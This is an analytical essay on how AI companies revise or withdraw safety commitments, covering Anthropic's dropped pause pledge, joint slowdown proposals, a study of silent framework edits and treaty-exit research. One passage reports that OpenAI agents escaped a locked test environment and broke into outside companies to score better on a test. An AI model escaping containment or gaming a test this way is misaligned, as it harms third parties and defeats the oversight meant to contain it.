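### Whether the withdrawal caused any of this

Most of these steps have better explanations than a successful negotiation by Anthropic, though the order of events is consistent with one. A defender of the company could argue that it showed unilateral commitments could not last, and that its largest rival was proposing a joint commitment within a year.

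The June proposal followed from the reasoning Anthropic had given in February. Someone who believes that no company can safely pause alone will naturally want all of them to be able to pause together. That belief can explain both the withdrawal and the proposal, so the withdrawal need not have caused the proposal. Anthropic could have made the proposal with the old policy still in place, and might have been more persuasive if it had.

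Security incidents explain much of what happened from July onwards. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement with more than 1,200 signatures, appeared a week later. It probably took longer than a week to organise, so the breach may have brought in signatories rather than started the effort. The breach also cannot explain Anthropic's call, which came in June.

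Employees signed the July statement, so their pressure certainly played a part, but they did not force reluctant managers to act. Amodei also signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Employees probably mattered more by making it safe for executives to say publicly what some of them already thought. OpenAI's leaders had held similar views for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier statement in which Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits of superintelligent systems.

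Government action is the best explanation for the Accord and for OpenAI's interest in federal rules. After Mythos, the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that face restrictions without clear rules have an obvious reason to ask for clear ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. California, New York and Illinois had also advanced safety laws, and OpenAI's Lehane welcomed these as the beginnings of a national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

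The withdrawal therefore played a small role. It was a prominent demonstration that a voluntary pause commitment could fail, and the July signatories made a similar point when they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. But people had been saying this long before February. Axios's list of the disclosures that built support for a slowdown begins with Mythos in April and omits the withdrawal. If Anthropic had kept its old policy, the breach, the restrictions and the faster progress would still have occurred, and most of these proposals would probably have followed.

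Schmidt's research suggests that, if companies behave like states, the withdrawal should have made it harder for Anthropic to reach agreements on other matters. That would count against even this small contribution, but nobody has measured it. Anthropic asked for any joint pause to be verified, and outside experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral body to confirm that everyone has slowed down. But fierce competitors would want that even if none of them had recently broken a promise, so these requests don't show that the withdrawal made agreement harder.

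### What the new texts oblige anyone to do

The proposals vary a good deal in what they demand, and most demand nothing yet.

| Text | Who has accepted it | What they must do | Dates and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, 4 June | Anthropic | Nothing until other developers agree | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | More than 1,200 employees | Nothing; it asks the American government to support new tools | None |
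| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies have agreed to its first dated steps | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits |
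| OpenAI's principles, 30 November | OpenAI | Nothing until developers agree on limits | No first limit, checker or penalty |

OpenAI's proposal contains the most restrictive idea and the largest gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. Downes, who writes a newsletter on online learning, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is slightly harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if someone other than the developer decided whether the demonstration was good enough.

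The companies would also need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. A language model predicts text one piece at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options each time. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

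A shared perplexity score would help companies bargain by giving them a number to negotiate over, as the postal union's members negotiated over tonnes of mail. For the scores to be comparable, companies would have to test their models on the same text, divided into pieces in the same way. Perplexity also misses some of what makes a system dangerous. A developer could make the same underlying model much more capable by giving it tools or running thousands of copies together. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

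The White House Accord is less demanding, but it is the only one of the five with dates. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to those dates. The commitments are voluntary, like those the companies made to the White House in 2023. The companies may be more reluctant to ignore the administration this time because it has already held back their models.

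None of the dated steps requires a company to pause. The auditors could still matter to Anthropic's conditional promise, which depends on evidence that competitors have contained their risks. Anthropic can currently say it doesn't have that evidence. An auditor inside each of the main American developers could supply some of it, if the standards due in January let auditors examine safeguards on the models themselves and publish what they find.

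## Whether outsiders can see that a commitment has changed

An auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will miss a promise that the company removed last month. Most other observers have the same difficulty, and it matters on all three accounts of withdrawal. If people don't know about a change, they can't trust the company less, excuse it because of the pressure it was under, or offer it better terms in response. Rivals can't copy the change either, although their policy staff probably read one another's frameworks more closely than the public does.

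### Treaty notices and company web pages

Researchers can look up a state's exit from a treaty in official records decades later, but AI companies' commitments have no such register. Each company decides which old versions to keep on its website and how to describe the changes there.

On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic writes that in February 2026 it "updated" its policy to reflect its current understanding of AI. That revision removed the pause commitment. Anthropic explained the removal at length elsewhere, but someone who relied on this entry to track the company's commitments would not learn about the removal.

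Companies also sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial, such as a corrected spelling or a new link, but Meta's changed its commitment. By late March 2025, Meta had deleted a few words from version 1.1 of its framework, so that the document no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available.

The closest thing to a public register is the Watchtower, run by a nonprofit called the Midas Project. It logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that the project also tracks violations. But it has no official standing, and it has to find unannounced edits itself.

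Journalists are sometimes the first to find a change. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its usage policies, which are rules for customers rather than a safety framework. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, reported that the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept uncovered it. The Intercept did so within days, but a ban on military use is easier to look for than a reworded test threshold.

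### How Zhu measured silent revision

Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, published the first systematic measurement of the problem in September 2026. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and each company's account of what it had changed. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

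A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu called a material change "announced" if someone reading only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was "partially announced" if the company named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without saying what had happened to it, and "silent" if the company did not identify even the kind of commitment.

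If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, and M is their total, then

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

In eight of the 12 pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392).

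| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

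The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. They contain another 88 material changes, and counting these as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. The rate also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, and including those would lower it.

Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments across the 12 pairs, of which 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. This doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the figure excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, those 230 would be just under half of all changes. The count also gives a promise to pause the same weight as a promise to review the policy every six months.

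On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. The companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. The vagueness could reflect a wish to look good, or the people writing the changelog may have been prouder of what they had added, but Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

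### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic left out

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crossed it if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, dropped the "2x" and replaced the dates with "historical rates". It also dropped "can", so a model now crosses the threshold only once somebody has used it this way. Outsiders could have tried to check whether the rate of progress had doubled since a known period, but the new wording gives them little to check against.

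Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. Because Google mentioned the definitions, Zhu classifies the change as partially announced, so it counts as silent only under the strict measure. Zhu found 23 weakenings across this revision and the next, and Google fully announced none of them.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, and Zhu counts the removal of the pause commitment as announced. But of the revision's 86 material changes, 58 were unannounced by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. For example, Anthropic did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It said how often it would publish Risk Reports, but not that it had dropped a rule requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power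 used to develop a model with improvements in methods.

Zhu also found an earlier change to the pause commitment itself, which Anthropic's changelog did not mention. From October 2024, if its ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance instead of pausing. This was a much milder change than the one in 2026, and Anthropic still promised to pause training in some circumstances. But people who relied on the changelog could have wrongly believed that the original promise stayed intact until February 2026.

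Longer explanations did not help much. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate had a correlation of −0.24 with the word count of the company's account and −0.58 with the number of separate items it listed, though eight pairs are too few to establish either correlation. Redlines are more reliable. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, but its written summaries missed two of them on the strict measure. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

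### How far to trust the figures

Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Zhu had also written the coding rules and knew which findings were hoped for. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study, which raises a concern about bias, although the study did not find Anthropic's revisions unusually open.

Other Claude models then recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which commitments had changed, but less well about whether the company had announced the change. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially uncertain, since it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate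 fell only from 67% to 64%.

The rate also depends on the size of the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so these companies may be no worse than banks or drug makers.

Even when a company does not announce a change, both versions of the commitment are usually public, and a patient reader can compare them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular use. He wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. Zhu found that OpenAI's twelve-item changelog did not mention a related footnote, which says that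 such models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original model was below the "high" threshold. Most customers and legislators lack Adler's knowledge of the subject and of where to look.

### Telling learning from retreat

A reader who finds a change still has to work out why the company made it. A company might raise a threshold because its old test kept flagging harmless models or because its next model was about to fail it, and the new wording could be identical in both cases.

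*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and concluded that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

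Vague wording makes it harder for outsiders to see that a commitment has changed. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Readers can see when a company raises a stated maximum, but a company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can accept more risk without editing its commitment, so even a complete changelog would not record the change.

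### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define a material modification, and the company can make the change before telling anyone. If a developer breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document, only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation.

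The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires somewhat more of the companies that sign it. Each update to a company's framework must have a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework has changed. The company must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update. Under a later measure, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

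A company can meet a duty to justify its changes without listing them. In February 2026, Microsoft explained that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That may be a good reason, but a reader would not learn from it that Microsoft had gone from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve. The European requirement to describe "how" a framework changed comes closer to requiring a list, but Zhu argues that a general line like Microsoft's would probably satisfy it too. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, and different companies in each group, we can conclude only that there is no sign of improvement yet.

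Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The AI Office could already make such a list for each signatory, since it receives every version.

The duty also has to cover the document that contains the commitment. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. If that division holds, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify removing the pause commitment, because that commitment was not in the legally binding document. Anthropic publishes a changelog for the compliance framework, and its March 2026 entry reports revised risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't check this against the earlier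 text, because Anthropic has removed the three previous versions from the portal that hosted them.

### Why a company might revise quietly

Mowshowitz writes that when Anthropic announced version 3.0, almost all mainstream coverage presented it as abandoning or walking back the company's core safety promises. Another company that saw that coverage might reasonably decide to say less about its own next revision.

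Suppose that withdrawing openly costs a company c in lost trust. If it revises quietly, there is a probability q that somebody notices, and it then loses c plus an extra penalty d for having kept quiet. Revising quietly is cheaper on average whenever

q × (c + d) < c

If c is 10 and outsiders notice 30% of quiet revisions, a company that faces no extra penalty for quietness expects to lose 3 by revising quietly and 10 by being open. For the company to lose less by being open, the extra penalty d would have to be more than 23, over twice the loss from the withdrawal itself. Critics do impose some penalty for quietness. Adler used the word "quietly" against OpenAI, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It is unknown whether such criticism comes close to the penalty needed.

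The incentive to change a commitment quietly is probably weak for famous promises. So many people knew about Anthropic's pause commitment that outsiders were almost certain to notice if it was removed, so the company would have gained little by trying to hide the change. The incentive is stronger for the thresholds, tests and definitions that determine when a famous promise applies. A company could keep its promise to pause but make it much less likely to apply by changing what counts as a dangerous model.

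SB 53 may add to the temptation, because a company can be fined for breaking its framework but not for weakening it. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed and complained that OpenAI would not admit it had failed to follow its plan "or update it before the release". If OpenAI had rewritten the requirement first, the accusation would have been much weaker. The company would still have had to publish a justification within 30 days, but it would not have had to state that the old requirement was gone.

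## Whether the one that withdraws loses trust and partners

A government cannot leave a treaty as quietly as a company can reword a threshold, because the United Nations keeps a public register of treaties, ratifications and withdrawals that any state can check. If governments react differently to the same withdrawal, it is probably not because some didn't know about it. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used this register to study whether a state that leaves a treaty loses partners afterwards, and which ones.

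### How Schmidt compared members with non-members

The register yielded 2,579 multilateral treaties, 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals for 1945 to 2010. In 572 of these withdrawals, one state left while the other parties remained bound. Schmidt kept only the 222 first exits of this kind, because one exit can prompt others, and governments that expected a second exit might already have changed their behaviour.

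He measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties another state ratified each year. Canada, for example, ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, so its score towards the United States that year was four. He then matched each member of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had joined about as many treaties with the leaver and traded with it about as much over the previous four years, and that had similar power and levels of democracy to the member.

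A small example shows the calculation. Suppose two members join three treaties with the leaver before the exit and one after it, while four non-members join four before and two after. The averages change as follows:

members: 1/2 − 3/2 = −1

non-members: 2/4 − 4/4 = −1/2

effect of the exit on members = −1 − (−1/2) = −1/2

Both groups cooperated less, but the members' average fell by half a treaty more than the other group's. Schmidt would attribute only that extra fall to their having been members.

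This comparison lets him test three theories. According to the signaling theory, an exit shows that a state's promises are unreliable, so members and non-members should both cooperate less with it, since both saw the exit. Goldsmith and Posner argue that exit is a by-product of changed interests, in which case cooperation with members should already be falling before the announcement. Schmidt's own "experiential" theory is that governments react mainly to promises broken to them, so only members should cooperate less, and only after the exit.

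### Members pulled back and outsiders did not

Schmidt reports in the *American Journal of Political Science* that members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver, relative to non-members, over the seven years from the announcement. An earlier draft gives the same figure, with yearly estimates that run from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% after four years.

A country that leaves a treaty loses a noticeable amount of cooperation but is far from isolated. An average treaty in the sample had about 25 members, and each joined about 2.1 treaties with the future leaver in the year before the exit. At that rate, the members together would have deposited about 368 ratifications over seven years (25 × 2.1 × 7). The estimate implies 29 fewer.

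Non-members' behaviour did not change significantly, which is the main evidence against a pure signaling account. Cooperation also did not usually fall before the exit. When Schmidt moved each exit date two years earlier, he found no drop in the main sample, which counts against the by-product theory. The leavers joined fewer treaties after the exit, but they didn't avoid the members in particular, so this decline does not explain the gap.

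The finding about non-members is less secure than the finding about members. The 7.9% estimate is a difference between the two groups, so it would be zero if an exit lowered everyone's trust equally. Schmidt's evidence that non-members did not react comes from a separate before-and-after comparison with no control group, which he says readers should treat with caution. Non-members do seem to have pulled back slightly after exits by major powers. The main effect is also smaller, at 2% to 3.4%, in a simpler regression, although Schmidt argues that this method is biased when the same states experience several exits.

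Ratifying a treaty is also a crude measure of trust, because a government that joins an agreement with fifty others is seldom thinking mainly about one of them. A defender of the signaling account could say that a state has a separate reputation with each partner, and that withdrawing hurt only its reputation with the members of the agreement it left. That would fit the data, but the defender would have to give up the account's distinctive prediction that non-members would also trust the state less.

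The finding is also awkward for the bargaining account, because a government that leaves to get better terms damages its relations with the states it wants them from.

### When members react more strongly

Members reacted more when an exit attracted more attention. Schmidt used four measures of attention, since no single one exists, and found larger effects for treaties deposited with the UN secretary-general, exits by major powers, treaties with at least 20 members, and the founding documents of international organisations. The result for large treaties also answers the objection that outsiders reacted less simply because they had not heard about the exit. If that were the reason, the gap between members and outsiders should have been widest for small, obscure treaties, but it was widest for large ones.

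The material harm an exit caused mainly affected how far the damage to cooperation spread. A state that leaves a trade or security agreement can hurt the other members directly, by closing a market or weakening a defence. Leaving an environmental treaty does a little harm to many countries, and leaving a human rights treaty mostly harms the leaver's own people. After both kinds of exit, members joined fewer treaties of the same broad kind. But exits from trade and security agreements also did substantial damage to cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties did less damage to cooperation on trade and security, and that damage may have begun before the exit.

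Schmidt found that the effects of exit were about the same whether or not the state got a new leader within six years. This is evidence against Brewster's suggestion that observers should forgive a state once the government responsible has left office. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a new leader can come from the old one's party and keep the policy.

### France and NATO in 1966

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. American troops had to leave the country, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, estimated that moving out would cost between $175 million and $275 million.

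France's exit should have damaged trust less than any other, because everyone expected it. De Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and the allies had been preparing since the summer of 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's State Department also told American missions in advance to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation".

American officials gave in to the temptation to retaliate within weeks. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked de Gaulle whether his order for American forces to leave France included the dead Americans in French military cemeteries. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, had urged civility before the exit but now wanted retribution. France still had troops in West Germany, and senior American officials pressed the Germans to set terms for their stay that France would not accept. The German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard,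 welcomed the idea and compared de Gaulle's conduct with Hitler's at the time of Munich.

Governments outside NATO reacted differently. *The Japan Times* ran 46 articles mentioning France and NATO that March and April, 20 of them on the front page, but none reported a comment on the crisis by a Japanese official. The Soviet ambassador to France said his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty. Neither reaction proves that these governments still trusted France. Japan had little reason to comment, and the Soviet Union would have welcomed a split in NATO whether or not it trusted de Gaulle.

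From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France relative to other states. France also lost influence over what its allies did. Britain revived its bid to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used France's isolation within the Community to secure a round of tariff cuts.

But the damage did not last. By 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, NATO members were joining treaties with France at the old rate. Schmidt thinks many of them had blamed de Gaulle personally and decided to wait until he was gone. Brewster would expect governments to behave this way, but Schmidt's wider results suggest that France was unusual. Few leaders dominate their country's foreign policy as de Gaulle did.

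### Investors and votes at the United Nations

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links withdrawal from an international organisation to worse perceptions of political risk and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. The damage varies with the prior reputations of the state and the organisation.

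The material losses were small on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked at economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total, and had expected this result for three reasons. States choose which organisations to leave, and presumably keep the memberships they most need. They can often get similar benefits elsewhere, and they may gain from leaving. The small average loss is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a state that left an organisation it depended on.

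These findings are mostly compatible with Schmidt's. The drop in new treaties may come largely from fellow members, as he would predict. The lost votes at the UN may too, since many of the voters there belong to the organisation the candidate has left. A candidate for the Security Council needs two-thirds of the votes, or 129 if all 193 countries take part. A candidate expecting 135 votes would fall short if seven aggrieved members withdrew their support, even if no outsider changed its vote.

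Investors are harder to fit into Schmidt's theory, because the organisation's members promised them nothing. Their loss of confidence looks like the general reaction that the signaling account predicts, but they may be reacting to whatever caused the exit. A government that has just won power by promising to leave agreements is a political risk before it leaves any, so the association between exit and lost confidence does not show whether investors are reacting to the exit or to its cause.

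Investors also give up much less by marking a country down than a government does by turning down a useful treaty. Plausibly, an exit makes many people slightly more doubtful about a state, but only those it let down are angry enough to act even when doing so hurts them too. In their later policy brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that withdrawal damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner. That is compatible with Schmidt's results if a damaged reputation often changes what outsiders think without changing which treaties they sign.

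### Companies that missed their climate targets

Company pledges to cut greenhouse gas emissions are closer to AI safety frameworks, since a firm makes them to the public and can drop them without anyone else's agreement. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. It found that 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 firms' targets disappeared, meaning the firms had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

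Some of those 320 had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, but others seem to have dropped a target they expected to miss. The researchers could work out the results of some disappeared targets from firms' reported emissions, and 63% of those would have failed.

The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes. Firms that failed also saw no significant change in the tone of their environmental press coverage, in their environmental ratings or in shareholder proposals, except that one agency gave lower ratings to firms that had missed an unambitious target. Firms had gained warmer coverage and better ratings by announcing their targets, yet they faced almost no penalty for missing them.

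This could mean that people did not care about the targets or did not know what had happened to them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, suggests lack of public awareness as a possible explanation. The three failures that did make the news give this some support. Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected, and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, from the day before an article with the failure in its headline to ten days after it. Both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two firms are far too few to establish an effect, and other news may have moved the shares.

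All three firms in the news had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish firms that are honest about failing more than firms that hide it. Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment, which made headlines around the world. On this evidence, it should have suffered more than a company that let such a promise lapse without announcing it, and it is a good case for studying who punishes a company for withdrawing.

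### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its safety image to court investors, staff and the public although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, presents itself as one member of a coalition. But the centre's newsletter says that it led the effort, and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

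Anthropic explained the removal of the pause commitment at great length, so the word "quietly" does not describe it. The word fits the smaller changes that Zhu found missing from the company's own accounts. But *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers cited the February decision in support of the statement, so they did have it in mind.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* has distinguished signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart. They disagree about AI. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of speeding up AI development. Some signatories have their own AI companies, including Thomas Wolf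 of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI.

The range of signatories makes the statement politically impressive but hard to use as evidence of lost trust. Signing shows that a person distrusted Anthropic in November, but they may not have trusted it in January either. Soares and Verdon probably never trusted it, for opposite reasons. The statement criticizes the weakened pledges, the race to self-improving AI and "self-serving regulation", and a person could have signed because of any one of these.

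### People who changed their minds

Better evidence comes from people quoted by Mowshowitz who had trusted Anthropic to some degree and then lost that trust. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, said he was slowly coming to a much darker view of how people at AI labs treat promises. Ruben Bloom recalled employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI, and later that the policy was the reason to worry less. One reader commented that he no longer took anything the company said at face value and would now assume that it would give in to pressure.

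The same reader was distressed that people who care about AI safety were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for, in his view, never taking safety seriously. Signaling alone doesn't easily explain this, because by his description OpenAI is the less reliable company. Schmidt's theory explains it easily, because these people felt that Anthropic had made them a promise and OpenAI had not.

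Other observers were less troubled. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and argued that the new commitments still mattered because outsiders could verify more of them. The researcher known as davidad had liked voluntary slowdowns in 2024 as steps towards a wider agreement, but he no longer thought such an agreement plausible and said Anthropic was doing the right thing. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on published risk reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises so slowly that no single moment causes alarm.

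Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also kept Anthropic in first place. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, more than three months after the withdrawal. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). It led in five of the six areas. Its grade was the same as in the previous winter, while OpenAI's fell. The institute nevertheless told Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, which several rivals had matched, and to "restore credibility of commitments".

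Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, also signed the November statement. The two positions are compatible, since the best of nine companies may still be unsafe, and C+ is not a high mark. The Index mostly grades what companies do and disclose, so a company's grade can hold steady while people lose faith in its promises. The Index also predates the summer's security incidents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. That may affect Mistral's rank, but it hardly affects Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

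### Investors, customers and staff

Investors were not deterred. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever. Buyers could read in the company's amended filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and could also read the statement published the day before.

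This shows that the withdrawal did not cut Anthropic off from capital, but not that investors trust its safety promises. A promise to stop training could have cost shareholders a great deal, so some may have valued the company more once the promise was gone. Others may care about its reputation for safety and think it is intact. The price is consistent with either view, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had kept the old policy.

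There is less evidence about customers, although few people would pay this price for a company if they expected its customers to leave. The clearest loss of a customer came from a commitment that Anthropic kept. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company forfeited its Pentagon contract by refusing unrestricted military use of its models. It lost that business immediately, while dropping the pause commitment led to no comparable loss.

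Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, drew wide attention when he announced on 8 September that he was resigning. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the resignation as especially striking because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity. But the resignation is weak evidence of how much the policy change hurt Anthropic, because only one person resigned, six months after the change, and he objected to both companies and to the race as a whole. Far more AI company employees stayed and signed the July statement on pacing, which was hardly a break with management, since Amodei signed it too.

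City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic answered Coxon by pointing to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The article does not mention that in February Anthropic had removed the policy's general promise to delay, though two conditional ones remain. Seven months later, Anthropic was still getting some credit for restraint from the policy, at least among readers who had not followed the details.

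### Who stands in the place of treaty members

Schmidt's members were promised something by the member that withdraws, and they lose something when it leaves. No group is in quite that position with an AI company, because Anthropic made its promise to the public at large. But some people relied on that promise much more than others, and those who did differ in what they can now refuse the company.

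| Group | How it relied on the promise | What it lost | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who joined for safety reasons | Took the job, and defended the company to friends | A reason for working there, though a pause could also have hurt their shares | Their work |
| AI safety researchers and campaigners | Gave the company goodwill and sent it recruits | An argument for supporting it | Endorsements and recruits |
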